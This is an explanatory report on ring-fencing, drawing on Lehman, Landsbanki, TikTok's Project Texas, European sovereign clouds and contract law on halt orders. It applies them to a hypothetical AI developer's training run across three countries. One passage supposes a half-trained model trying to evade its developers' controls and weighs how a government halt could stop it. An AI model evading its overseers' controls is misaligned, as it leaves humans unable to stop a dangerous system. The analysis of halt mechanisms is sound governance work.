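Regulators kept the assets for local creditors and customers. On September 15, 2008, the day the American investment bank failed, Japan ordered Lehman's Tokyo unit to keep its assets in the country, Germany froze Lehman's German bank, and a London judge put outside accountants in charge of Lehman's main European company. Regulators call this ring-fencing, which means keeping a company's local assets, data or management under local control and apart from the rest of the group. Each country has a reason to ring-fence, even when all of them would lose less by cooperating.

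### One business in thousands of companies

Lehman consisted of 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). Other counts vary widely depending on what they include. Lehman's lines of business did not match its legal entities, and staff could make a trade in one company and record it in another.

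Lehman's parent company in New York controlled the cash. Pearson (2008), in *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson*, says the London company did not control its own bank accounts when he and three colleagues from the accounting firm PwC took it over, although it had reported assets of more than $450 billion the year before. The parent sent it the money it needed during each trading day. Much of the London company's technology ran from the United States and India.

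### How the group split in a day

At 11 p.m. on Sunday, September 14, Lehman's New York headquarters told the London directors that it would send no more cash. At 7:56 the next morning, a judge put four of Lehman's British companies into administration, a procedure in which outside accountants run an insolvent company for the benefit of its creditors. The accountants had first met the directors on Sunday afternoon.

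Lehman's London administrators found no cash they could use. They borrowed from an investment firm to pay September's wages, and opened accounts at the Bank of England because a commercial bank might have kept any deposits to cover Lehman's debts. About $8.2 billion had apparently moved from London to the American companies before the administration began. *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal* reports that the administrators went to court to get it back. The transfers may have been routine cash pooling rather than a last-minute raid, but either way the London creditors were short of the money.

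Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, acted an hour before London. At 3 p.m. in Tokyo (7 a.m. in London), it issued an order to protect customers of Lehman's Tokyo unit from the risk that money would flow out to Lehman companies overseas (Financial Services Agency, *Administrative Actions on Lehman Brothers Japan Inc*, 2008). The unit had to keep assets in Japan equal to its liabilities there, according to Capital FM's *Japan halts Lehman operations*. A second order the same day suspended most of the unit's business until September 26.

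The German regulator's freeze on payments by Lehman's German bank hurt creditors in Britain, because Lehman's London company had deposited $1 billion of its clients' cash with the bank. At first, the London administrators could only demand repayment and ask the regulator not to release the money to anyone else.

By 2009 there were at least 75 separate Lehman insolvency proceedings around the world, according to Morgan Lewis' *Caught in the Corporate Web* (2009). In May that year, representatives of Lehman companies in seven countries signed a legally non-binding protocol on sharing information and coordinating their work. The London administrators did not join, according to The Royal Gazette's *Lehman strikes protocol agreement for dealing with foreign entities*. Officials in this position each owe duties to one company's creditors, and helping another company's creditors may conflict with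 those duties.

### How long people waited

Customers of Lehman's American brokerage recovered their property much sooner than customers of its London company. According to SIPC (2009), the body that protects customers of failed US brokers, more than 135,000 accounts holding about $140 billion moved to other firms immediately after the brokerage entered liquidation on September 19. The Federal Reserve had lent the brokerage enough to keep operating that week, while the London company had lost its only source of cash.

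Some hedge fund clients of Lehman's London company told its administrators that they might not survive without their money. The administrators returned or released $12.2 billion of client assets in 2009. Ordinary creditors received their first payment, about 25% of what they were owed, in November 2012, and had the full amount by 2014, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*. A judge allowed the administration to end in October 2025, after 17 years. By then the company had paid every creditor in full with interest, according to Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* (2025).

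The parent's creditors recovered much less. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* gives an initial estimate of 21 cents on the dollar, though later payments appear to have exceeded it. Ring-fencing does not explain the whole gap, because a parent receives only what is left in a subsidiary after the subsidiary has paid its own creditors. But the gap shows why a regulator would want assets to stay in the local company. The paper also cites an estimate that the abrupt bankruptcy filing destroyed up to $75 billion. Much of that loss came from Lehman's failure to plan for bankruptcy, and some analysts dispute the largest part of the estimate.

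### Britain's anti-terrorism order against an Icelandic bank

Three weeks after Lehman failed, Britain used an anti-terrorism statute to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank with many British savers. Iceland had put Landsbanki into receivership and guaranteed deposits at its Icelandic branches, but not at its overseas ones. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) says the British finance ministry feared that Iceland would use the bank's assets to protect only Icelandic savers. The order took effect at 10:10 a.m. on October 8, ten minutes after ministers made it and nearly two hours before Parliament received it.

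Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the Treasury could freeze assets if it reasonably believed that a foreign government or resident had harmed the British economy or was likely to. It did not need to show a link to terrorism. HM Treasury's *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) named Iceland's government, central bank and financial regulator as well as Landsbanki. Anyone who moved the frozen funds without a license faced up to two years in prison.

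Britain had better options with Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, because the bank's main British business was a subsidiary. That same day the authorities put the subsidiary into administration and transferred its internet savings accounts to the Dutch bank ING. Landsbanki had taken its British deposits through a branch, so there was no British company to take over.

Parliament's Treasury Committee later concluded that the 2001 Act stigmatized anyone subject to it and that Britain lacked a suitable alternative (UK Parliament, *Report on Icelandic banks*, 2009). The Government of Iceland (2009) took legal advice on overturning the order, and its ambassador wrote to every member of both Houses of Parliament. Britain lifted the freeze in June 2009, which the committee winding up Landsbanki (2009) welcomed as a step towards getting the best price for the bank's assets.

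The 2001 Act might also let the Treasury freeze money that the example company's American parent held in Britain, if the Treasury believed the training run would damage the British economy. The freeze would make it harder for the parent to pay its British bills, but it would not switch off any machines.

### Why each country seizes first

Suppose a failed bank has creditors in countries A and B. Each government can either cooperate in a single orderly sale of the whole bank or seize the local assets for its own creditors. The table gives invented losses in billions of dollars, with A's loss first.

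| | B cooperates | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 10, 10 | 30, 5 |
| **A seizes** | 5, 30 | 20, 20 |

Seizing cuts A's loss from 10 to 5 if B cooperates, and from 30 to 20 if B also seizes. A therefore does better by seizing whether or not B does, and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both seize and lose 40 between them instead of the 20 they would have lost by cooperating.

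A binding promise of compensation would change the result. If a government that seized assets alone had to pay 12 to the other government, it would lose 17 instead of 5, and the other would lose 18 instead of 30. Each government would then do better by cooperating, whatever the other did. But the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision thought a broad agreement to share losses was both unlikely and unenforceable, because governments answer to their own taxpayers. Belgium, France and Luxembourg did share guarantees for the bank Dexia in 2008, roughly in proportion to the stakes that their investors and public bodies already held. That same autumn, the Belgian and Dutch governments split another bank, Fortis, along national lines, although they had long supervised it together.

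The Isle of Man was in the same position as the country that loses 30. Kaupthing's bank there had lent about half its money to Kaupthing's British subsidiary. When Britain put that subsidiary into administration, more than £590 million of the Isle of Man bank's money was stuck in Britain. Only about £100 million was left on the island for depositors who had put in £840 million.

The payoffs are based on the assumption that seizing assets destroys value, but members of the Basel committee disagreed about this. Some argued that the threat of ring-fencing pushes the home country to deal with a weak bank early, and that local units with their own money are more resilient. Others replied that trapping cash in one country makes the rest of the group more likely to fail. *Making Resolution Robust* (2012), published by the IIF, an association of international banks, calls national ring-fencing and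 similar measures "unnecessary and disproportionate". The IIF's members had an interest in moving money freely, but the German freeze on London's client cash supports their point that such measures do damage.

### Do the banking reforms work?

The Basel committee recommended planning for ring-fencing rather than relying on preventing it. Since 2016 the United States has required foreign banks with at least $50 billion in American subsidiaries to put them under a US holding company with its own capital and risk management. If the foreign parent fails, American officials have a local company with that capital and managers they can instruct. Some governments require similar separation for national security reasons.

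Large banks must also write resolution plans, which set out how to wind the bank down without a repeat of Lehman. A plan has to deal with the dependencies that Pearson's team discovered only after taking over, such as who controls the cash and where the computers are.

Contractual stays deal with a different problem. Lehman's trading partners could end many of their derivatives contracts once a Lehman company became insolvent, and thousands did. This left the London company holding the investments it had bought to offset those contracts while the market was falling. Governments can pause such terminations by law, but the Federal Reserve Board's *Study on International Coordination Relating to Bankruptcy Process for Nonbank Financial Institutions* (2011) lists the difficulty of applying a pause across borders among the main barriers to cooperation. In 2014 eighteen large banks therefore agreed,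 in their contracts with one another, to respect a short pause imposed under foreign law. The example company's Norwegian landlord could similarly agree in the lease to cut the power when the US government orders a halt, even though US officials have no authority in Norway.

The bank failures of March 2023 only partly tested the reforms. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had moved its British business into a separate subsidiary the year before. When the parent failed on a Friday, the Bank of England was able to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1 by Monday morning, and its customers kept their money. Depositors at the bank's Cayman Islands branch, which was legally part of the American bank, did not get the full protection that depositors in the United States received.

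Credit Suisse was much closer to Lehman in size and complexity. It had an American holding company and a resolution plan, but the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the plan, with an emergency ordinance that removed the shareholders' right to vote on the deal. Foreign regulators therefore did not have to choose between respecting a Swiss resolution and seizing local assets, and the contractual stays remain untested on a bank of that size.

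Japan's regulators used the same legal provision to keep assets in the country when the American broker MF Global failed (Financial Services Agency, *Administrative Actions on MF Global FXA Securities, Ltd*, 2011) and again after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed (FTX Japan, *Notice on Administrative Action*, 2023). There is fairly good evidence that keeping assets separate locally protects local customers, but much less that governments would refrain from seizing assets in a large failure.

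### Seizing chips and model weights

With suitable legislation, Britain could treat the example company as Japan treated Lehman. It could seize the Slough premises, the chips and the local copy of the weights, and forbid the subsidiary from sending anything abroad.

Seizing chips is like seizing cash, because the parent can no longer use them. But seizing the British copy of the weights would leave the parent with its other copies, so the run could continue more slowly in the United States and Norway.

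If Britain also had the training code, it could use the seized chips and weights to finish the model itself, and the other two governments could do the same at their sites. Ring-fencing a bank leaves its creditors competing for less money, but ring-fencing a training run could lead to three governments each building the model. If the model is dangerous, that is worse than the original run.

Britain would have to disconnect the site before the parent could lock the subsidiary out, which the parent might do as quickly as Lehman's New York headquarters cut off London's cash. Britain would not need to reach the weights before another government, since both could have a copy. Even after the site was disconnected, the subsidiary might still depend on the group's software. Three years after Lehman failed, its London administrators were still reducing their reliance on outside IT services, a change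 that saved more than $200 million a year.

Britain could require the subsidiary to keep a complete working copy in advance, much as the United States requires foreign banks to keep capital within its borders. That would make the British site more resilient, but it would also give thieves another target and make an American halt easier to defy.

Delay also does more harm in a dispute over AI. Lehman's London creditors waited years for their money but received interest, whereas a checkpoint locked away for that long would be nearly worthless.

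## Can a local unit be built to answer to one government only?

A government can take away most of a foreign owner's control over a local company, as the United States does with some defense contractors. Making the company independent of the owner's technology is much harder. TikTok offered the US government an American unit with a separate board, and the right to shut the app down. Officials rejected the offer, partly because TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, would still have written the code. An AI unit that didn't need its parent could defy a foreign halt, including a justified one.

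### Foreign owners and classified work

A foreign company can own an American firm that does classified work if the owner accepts limits on its control. The test in the eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* is whether the owner could use its power to expose secrets or "adversely affect performance" of a classified contract. A parent that told its American subsidiary to stop training a model for the Pentagon would probably meet the second part of that test.

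The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets contractors, has three agreements for firms under effective foreign control. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out the usual terms.

| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement | Voting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Three outside directors, one or two company officers, one or two people representing the owner | Three proxy holders and any directors they elect | Three trustees and any directors they elect |
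| What the owner still decides | Votes its shares and has a say in running the business | Whether to approve five major steps | The same five, but the trustees hold legal title to the company |
| How the government checks | Annual report and compliance review | Annual report and compliance review | Annual report and compliance review |

The outside directors, proxy holders and trustees are all US citizens with security clearances. Each agreement lasts five years. Under a special security agreement, outside directors must outnumber the owner's directors, according to 2023 slides from NDIA, a defense industry association. The firm may still need a special government finding before it can see the most sensitive information, but a firm with proxy holders or trustees does not need one because its owner has handed them its votes.

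Proxy holders need the owner's approval only to sell a large part of the firm's assets, pledge its stock, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. The owner can block those steps but cannot order the firm to do anything. Under ordinary company law, the American parent in the example can replace its UK subsidiary's directors if they refuse to stop. It could not do so if the subsidiary had a British version of a proxy board.

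DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* describes proxy holders' duty as serving the company's best interests in a way consistent with US national security, so they do not simply work for the government. The firm must also have the structure and money to survive as an independent business. That is realistic for a radar manufacturer with its own factory and engineers, but much less so for a laboratory that does 30% of a training run with code it shares with its parent.

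### How CFIUS uses similar agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks. It can impose similar conditions on companies that do no classified work. According to Vinson & Elkins' *TikTok and Oracle Ink Data-Storage Agreement in Apparent Effort to Avoid Further*, CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal or refer the deal to the president, who can block it.

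The CFIUS definition of control in the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* covers the power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", and that power can come from shares, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement. An owner therefore can't escape review by promising not to use its votes. It usually has to negotiate an agreement that lets the government check on it.

A lawyer at Ropes & Gray (2023) considered the TikTok draft's inspection rights and outside monitor fairly typical, but had never seen language go so far in creating a structure with "allegiance to the United States".

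### Project Texas

CFIUS began questioning ByteDance in 2019 about its purchase of Musical.ly, an app it had relaunched as TikTok. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. ByteDance sued, the Biden administration agreed to pause the case, and the two sides spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating an alternative, which TikTok called Project Texas.

TikTok's plan centered on a new Delaware subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) describes the plan, based on a briefing by TikTok executives. USDS would employ everyone who handled American users' data, worked on the app's code and internal systems, or moderated what Americans saw. It would have its own engineers, lawyers and human resources staff, all US citizens or green card holders, and the US government could reject any of them. About half of TikTok's US employees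 had moved to USDS by January 2023.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) contains the draft agreement of August 23, 2022. USDS would have three directors with no past or present ties to ByteDance, and none could take office if the government objected. They would have to put US national security first, "as determined by" the agencies monitoring the agreement, and USDS's interests second. The draft specified whom the unit would serve much more clearly than a proxy board does.

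ByteDance kept more influence over USDS's parent, TikTok Inc., the California company that ran the American app. ByteDance employees could hold two of the five or more seats on TikTok Inc.'s board. The chair of USDS would also sit on that board and could veto decisions affecting the agreement. But TikTok Inc. would control American business strategy and new features, and it would set the limits for USDS's budget.

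The American software company Oracle would host TikTok's US app in its cloud, monitor the data going in and out, and inspect the source code. Software could run only after Oracle had digitally signed it. Oracle would also send updates to Apple's and Google's app stores, so ByteDance could not put an unchecked version on American phones.

TikTok put the cost of USDS at $1.5 billion to set up and $700 million to $1 billion a year to run, or $5 billion to $6.5 billion over the first five years. These are the company's own estimates, and it had a reason to show how much it was willing to spend. Some of the cost came from hiring two people for the same job, because the global company and USDS each needed someone to do it.

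**The shutdown right.** The draft listed twelve events that would oblige TikTok to cut off American users within three days. They included running code that Oracle had not reviewed, blocking Oracle's inspectors, and underfunding USDS. If TikTok did not carry out the shutdown fully, the government could tell Oracle to do it. Service could resume only with the government's written consent. None of the AI instruments in Perez's survey has a shutdown rule like this.

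One of the twelve events dealt with a conflict between governments. TikTok had to shut down in the United States if it could not meet its obligations because it lacked a necessary approval from China. By refusing approval, Beijing could therefore have forced the American app to shut down, but it could not have kept the app running on terms that Washington had rejected.

### Why officials rejected it

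The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, recorded the government's reasons when it upheld the law that later forced a sale. Some American data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance executives would still have directed parts of the US business. Officials doubted that they could detect violations or that Oracle could review the code adequately. They also expected USDS staff to give in to pressure from ByteDance, regardless of the formal reporting structure.

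TikTok's own evidence supported the government's case. The company told the court that ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code", including the engine that recommends videos. Storing that engine in Oracle's cloud gave Oracle a chance to inspect it, but engineers in China would have kept writing it.

The two sides also disagreed about what TikTok called the "kill switch". TikTok considered it a remedy of unparalleled "magnitude" for a CFIUS agreement. The government objected that it had far from complete discretion to use it, and the agreement's text supports this. All twelve events that would trigger it involve a failure to meet the agreement's terms or a problem with money or approvals, so officials could not shut the app down simply because they had concluded that it was dangerous. A halt right written this way would suit AI poorly, because a developer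 could follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model.

The case against Project Texas depended heavily on prediction. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The judges decided that the adequacy of the plan was a national security judgment and declined to substitute their own.

Congress had by then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app in the United States after January 19, 2025, so the government could enforce the law without ByteDance's cooperation. A sale would lift the ban only if the president found that it ended Chinese control and ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

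On January 17, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* that the law did not violate TikTok's right to free speech. The justices relied on the risk to Americans' data. The test they applied did not require the government to choose the least restrictive solution, so they did not need to decide whether Project Texas would have worked.

### The 2026 joint venture

President Trump put off enforcing the law while the parties negotiated. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, and created TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which has a seven-member board, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done* (2026). Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, each own 15%. According to Outlook Business, the new investors together hold 50%, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance holds 19.9%.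 ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the 2024 law treats a company with owners from an adversary country as foreign-controlled.

TikTok's US venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud, according to To Vima. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the algorithm, code and moderation decisions as under the venture's control. But the venture oversees only part of TikTok's US operations, according to Caixin Global (2025), and TikTok's global chief executive sits on the venture's board.

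Fortune (2026) considers the arrangement largely the same as Project Texas, with one main difference, which is that ownership has changed so that ByteDance can no longer outvote the other shareholders. That change matters, but it does not settle how far an American unit can depend on ByteDance's technology and still be independent of the company, the question that troubled officials in 2022. Retraining an algorithm changes what it recommends, but the venture still starts from ByteDance's design. The law lets the president decide whether a sale is good enough, so the approval is weak evidence that the separation works technically.

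### Europe's sovereign clouds

European governments have the same worry about American companies, which supply most of their cloud computing. In response, the American providers have helped create "sovereign" clouds, which have local staff, local data centers and some protection from foreign orders.

Amazon opened a local cloud unit in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. German companies operate it, and Amazon designed it to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Authorized staff living in the EU can use a copy of the source code in an emergency, but Amazon still owns the unit. In France, Microsoft and Google have gone further by licensing their technology to clouds under French control: Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, and S3NS, which Thales controls.

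The evidence suggests that a cloud owned by an American company might not be able to refuse an order from Washington. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, to guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. The CLOUD Act can apply even when a European subsidiary holds the data.

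Shutdown orders are a different problem. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denies cutting off services to the court. Microsoft had promised that spring to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services in court, and to keep backup code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. The promise to go to court offers some protection, but it implies that Microsoft would obey the order if it lost.

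Bleu and S3NS are better placed, because their French owners do not take instructions from an American parent. But they still run American software, and US export controls can follow a product after it leaves the country, as happened to Dresser France in 1982. The US government could also forbid Microsoft or Google to send updates. The French clouds could probably keep running the version they had, but they would gradually become less secure. No government has publicly ordered any of these companies to shut down.

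### What an independent AI unit would need

Suppose Britain wanted the example company's Slough site to answer only to British ministers. It might want the site to keep running when the United States ordered a halt, or to stay stopped when the parent company wanted to restart it. These aims require quite different preparations.

| | To keep running without the parent | To stay stopped despite the parent |
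|---|---|---|
| Weights | A full checkpoint that local staff can decrypt | A lock on the local copy, with no way to send it abroad |
| Code | A complete copy and the right to change it | A block on any software that a British inspector has not signed |
| Staff | Enough people in Britain to run and repair the training | Managers whom the parent cannot dismiss for refusing to restart |
| Chips | Local machines, with spares and technicians | A power or network switch outside the parent's control |
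| Credentials | British administrator accounts that California cannot cancel | The removal of the parent's remote access |
| Funds | Cash for wages, rent and electricity until the run ends | Cash for wages and security while the machines are idle |

Keeping the site running is the harder of the two. Slough would need 200 days to finish the run alone, and during that time it would have to pay for electricity without help from California and replace chips as they failed. American export controls could make the replacements hard to get. A well-prepared unit might still finish this model, because it would already have the weights and most of the hardware. Building the next model would be much harder, because the unit would need new chips and could no longer use the parent's research.

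The written plan would not be enough to show that the unit was independent. TikTok could describe USDS as separate while its engineers still relied on colleagues at ByteDance. Britain could find similar weaknesses by disconnecting Slough from California for a couple of weeks and seeing what broke. The parent would hate this because it would slow the run, but it is hard to think of a more convincing test.

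Keeping a local unit stopped is easier, and Project Texas is a useful model. A British company could hold the signing key for the Slough machines, as Oracle did for TikTok's software, and refuse to sign training jobs during a halt. AI is harder to inspect than an app in one respect, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line to find out what it will do. This matters less for a halt, because the inspector only has to recognize that the machines are training something, although a company might try to disguise a training job as ordinary use.

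The lock would cover only Slough, so the parent could continue the run elsewhere.

### A unit that can refuse a halt

The features that protect Slough from an unjustified American order would also protect it from a justified one. Suppose engineers in California find that the half-trained model is trying to evade their controls, and the US government orders the parent to stop everywhere. If Slough were an ordinary subsidiary, the parent could cancel the jobs at all three sites within hours. If Slough had its own board, credentials and code, the parent could stop only 70% of the run, and the other 30% would continue until someone in London agreed to stop it.

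British ministers might agree at once, but they would be relying on evidence from a foreign company and a foreign government, and their own advisers would need time to examine it. Ministers might also suspect that the US government wanted the model for itself. The unit's directors could not settle the matter either if their first duty was to British national security "as determined by" those ministers.

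If Britain mainly feared the model, it could avoid much of this danger by taking only the power to keep Slough stopped and leaving the parent able to shut the site down as well. Either side could then stop the work, and both would have to agree before it restarted. However, Britain could lose the site whenever Washington chose, as it lost Fable in June 2026. A government that fears losing access to AI more than it fears the AI itself will not want that.

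Other host states would have the same reason to protect themselves. If all three of the example company's sites could work alone, an order to the parent would no longer be enough to stop the run, because each government would have to halt the site in its own country.

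## Who pays for computing capacity that a halt makes unusable?

The developer usually pays. Under large contracts for computing capacity, the customer owes the fees whether or not it uses the machines, and a halt order normally forbids using the machines but not paying for them. English courts rarely excuse a company from a debt because its own government has interfered. The developer is much better off if the order is addressed to the data center, because a supplier that cannot provide capacity usually cannot charge for it.

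### What developers have promised to pay

In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter, a figure reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In total, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

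Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company told investors, in a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

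Some of the commitments are easier to leave. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which covers a slightly earlier filing, counts $213.8 billion in agreements that have termination rights or unmet conditions. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can end the three big cloud agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. But either side can end the agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in early 2027. In a long halt, a right like that would help a developer more than any of the legal defenses below.

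Developers accept these terms partly because capacity at short notice costs much more. But their own customers make no such commitments. Many of Anthropic's customers, for example, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A halt on access would therefore cut a developer's income immediately, while it still had to pay for the capacity. A halt that covered only training would cost the developer less, because it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

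Suppliers cannot easily forgive the payments, because many of them have borrowed to buy the chips. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A loan agreement for the cloud company CoreWeave, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, refers by name to a contract with OpenAI, which suggests the lenders cared about OpenAI's payments as well as the machines.

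### What the contracts say about government orders

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event beyond its control, such as a war or a flood, stops it from doing what it promised. English law has no general rule of this kind, so the result depends on the wording of the clause.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025 and published with some passages redacted, counts "government actions or restrictions" as force majeure if the affected party cannot reasonably get around them. But the clause does not excuse payments. OpenAI can stop paying only for services that CoreWeave fails to provide, and it can cancel the affected order if the failure lasts 30 days.

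Who pays therefore depends partly on who receives the halt order. If the US government told OpenAI to stop training, CoreWeave's machines would still be available, and OpenAI would probably have to keep paying for them. If a regulator with authority over CoreWeave made it suspend the service, the fees would stop unless the suspension resulted solely from OpenAI's own breach of the contract, which requires OpenAI to obey the law. So if OpenAI defied a halt order and the regulator then made CoreWeave suspend the service, OpenAI might have to pay for machines it could no longer use.

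CoreWeave's December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is harsher on the customer. Its force majeure clause lists "acts of government" but protects only CoreWeave. Even if a government shut down the service, Meta would have to keep paying for a period whose length is redacted. If Meta refused to pay and CoreWeave ended the contract, Meta would owe all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earned by selling the machines or transferring them to someone else.

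Many force majeure clauses apply only if the affected party could not have overcome the problem with "reasonable endeavours". The UK Supreme Court limited that duty in *RTI v. MUR Shipping* (2024). MUR had agreed to carry bauxite for RTI in return for payment in US dollars. US sanctions on RTI's parent company then made late payment likely. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the conversion costs, but MUR refused and suspended its shipments. The court ruled for MUR because reasonable endeavours do not include accepting something different from what the contract promised, unless the contract clearly says so.

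A developer could use this ruling if its contract had a clause excusing late payment. For example, if a US order blocked its dollar payments to a Norwegian supplier, the supplier could not stop the developer from relying on the clause just by offering to accept kroner.

### Illegality where the payment is due

An English court will not enforce an obligation to do something that is unlawful in the country where it must be done, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Court of Appeal finds payment obligations under letters of credit suspended*. The rule comes from *Ralli Bros* (1920), in which English merchants had hired a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with half the freight charge payable on arrival. Before the ship arrived, Spain capped the freight charge for jute below the contract price. The Court of Appeal held that the merchants did not owe the excess, because Spanish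 law forbade them to pay it in Spain.

A ban on payment in the debtor's own country does not by itself excuse the debtor from paying. In *Kleinwort* (1939), a Hungarian company owed money to a London bank, and Hungarian law forbade it to pay without official permission. The Court of Appeal made it pay anyway, because the money was due in London, where payment was legal. The opposite rule would let any government release its companies from their foreign debts by forbidding them to pay.

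A 2020 judgment called the *Ralli Bros* rule a "narrow gateway" because it applies only when the contract itself requires an act that is illegal where it must be performed. Conflict of Laws' *Foreign illegality and English courts* finds parts of a 2025 ruling on EU sanctions hard to reconcile with that limit, so the rule may be broadening slightly.

Another case from 2025 suggests that the kind of order matters too. Litasco, an oil trader, sued a Mauritanian bank that cited Mauritanian court orders as its reason for not paying (High Court, 2025). According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Limitations to Ralli Bros rule on illegality at place of performance* (2025), the rule does not cover foreign court orders, and in any case the only place that counted was Switzerland, where the payment was due. If a campaign group persuaded a Norwegian judge to ban a training run, the injunction might therefore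 help a developer less in an English court than a Norwegian statute would.

Contracts in dollars are more complicated because large dollar payments normally pass through a bank in New York. UniCredit relied on this when it refused to pay aircraft lessors under letters of credit connected with Russia. The trial judge thought the bank could have avoided the problem under US law by paying in cash if necessary, as the Court of Appeal (2024) recounts. The appeal judges rejected the US-law defense because UniCredit had not taken reasonable steps to get an American license. They left open whether routing a payment through New York makes the United States a place of performance, according to Brick Court Chambers. A developer that owes dollars abroad should therefore apply for a license as soon as Washington blocks the payment.

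### The Libyan deposits in London

On January 8, 1986, President Reagan froze Libyan government property held by American companies, including their foreign branches. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank had accounts with Bankers Trust in New York and London. According to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*, the New York office should have moved about $165.2 million to London the day before the freeze. Bankers Trust refused to hand over the money, and the Libyan bank sued it in London for almost $300 million.

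Bankers Trust argued that sums of hundreds of millions of dollars are transferred only through New York, where the freeze made the transfer illegal. The High Court ruled against it in *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Company* (1987), holding that English law governed the London account and that the customer was entitled to demand its money there in banknotes. Bankers Trust could therefore pay without doing anything in New York, although it would be odd to hand over so much cash. The journal article *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts* finds it surprising that the "humble banknote" decided such a case.

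Because the London office was only a branch, American law bound it, and the US government could punish the bank for paying. The English judge still held the bank to its contract. An American AI developer that owed money in Norway under English law would be in much the same position, even if it had no separate subsidiary there.

### Frustration

Frustration ends a contract when an event that neither party caused makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what they agreed. It frees both parties from their future obligations. Judges apply it sparingly, since companies can plan for such events in their contracts.

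A government stop order frustrated a contract in *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr* (1918). In July 1914 a construction firm agreed to build a reservoir for London within six years. In 1916 the Ministry of Munitions ordered it to stop work because of the war. The water board pointed to a clause that gave the builders more time for delays however caused, but the House of Lords held that the clause was not meant for an interruption this long. By the time the builders could resume, prices and conditions would have changed so much that the contract would be a different one.

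In *Canary Wharf v. European Medicines Agency* (2019), a tenant in a position closer to an AI developer's lost. The agency had a 25-year lease on offices in London and no right to end it early. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU moved the agency to Amsterdam. The agency argued that Brexit would frustrate the lease and so end it. The judge disagreed because the offices were still usable, the lease let the agency pass them on to another tenant, and the limits EU law placed on the agency did not make anything illegal in London. He also thought the EU had partly caused the problem by the way it handled the move.

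That last point would not count against an ordinary developer, which does not control its government. The rest of the reasoning fits a halt well, because Norwegian machines still work when a US order bars one American company from using them.

### American law

Section 264 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, applies to a wider range of government orders. It covers performance that becomes impracticable because a party has to comply with a "domestic or foreign governmental regulation or order", whether or not the order comes from the country where performance is due.

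But the order must still prevent the party from meeting its obligations, and a customer's main obligation is usually to pay. New York courts apply this requirement strictly. In 1987 the state's highest court refused to excuse a skating rink that could no longer get the insurance its lease required, holding that performance must be objectively impossible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, New York appeals courts required shops to pay rent for periods when the state had closed them.

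### The example company's Norwegian contract

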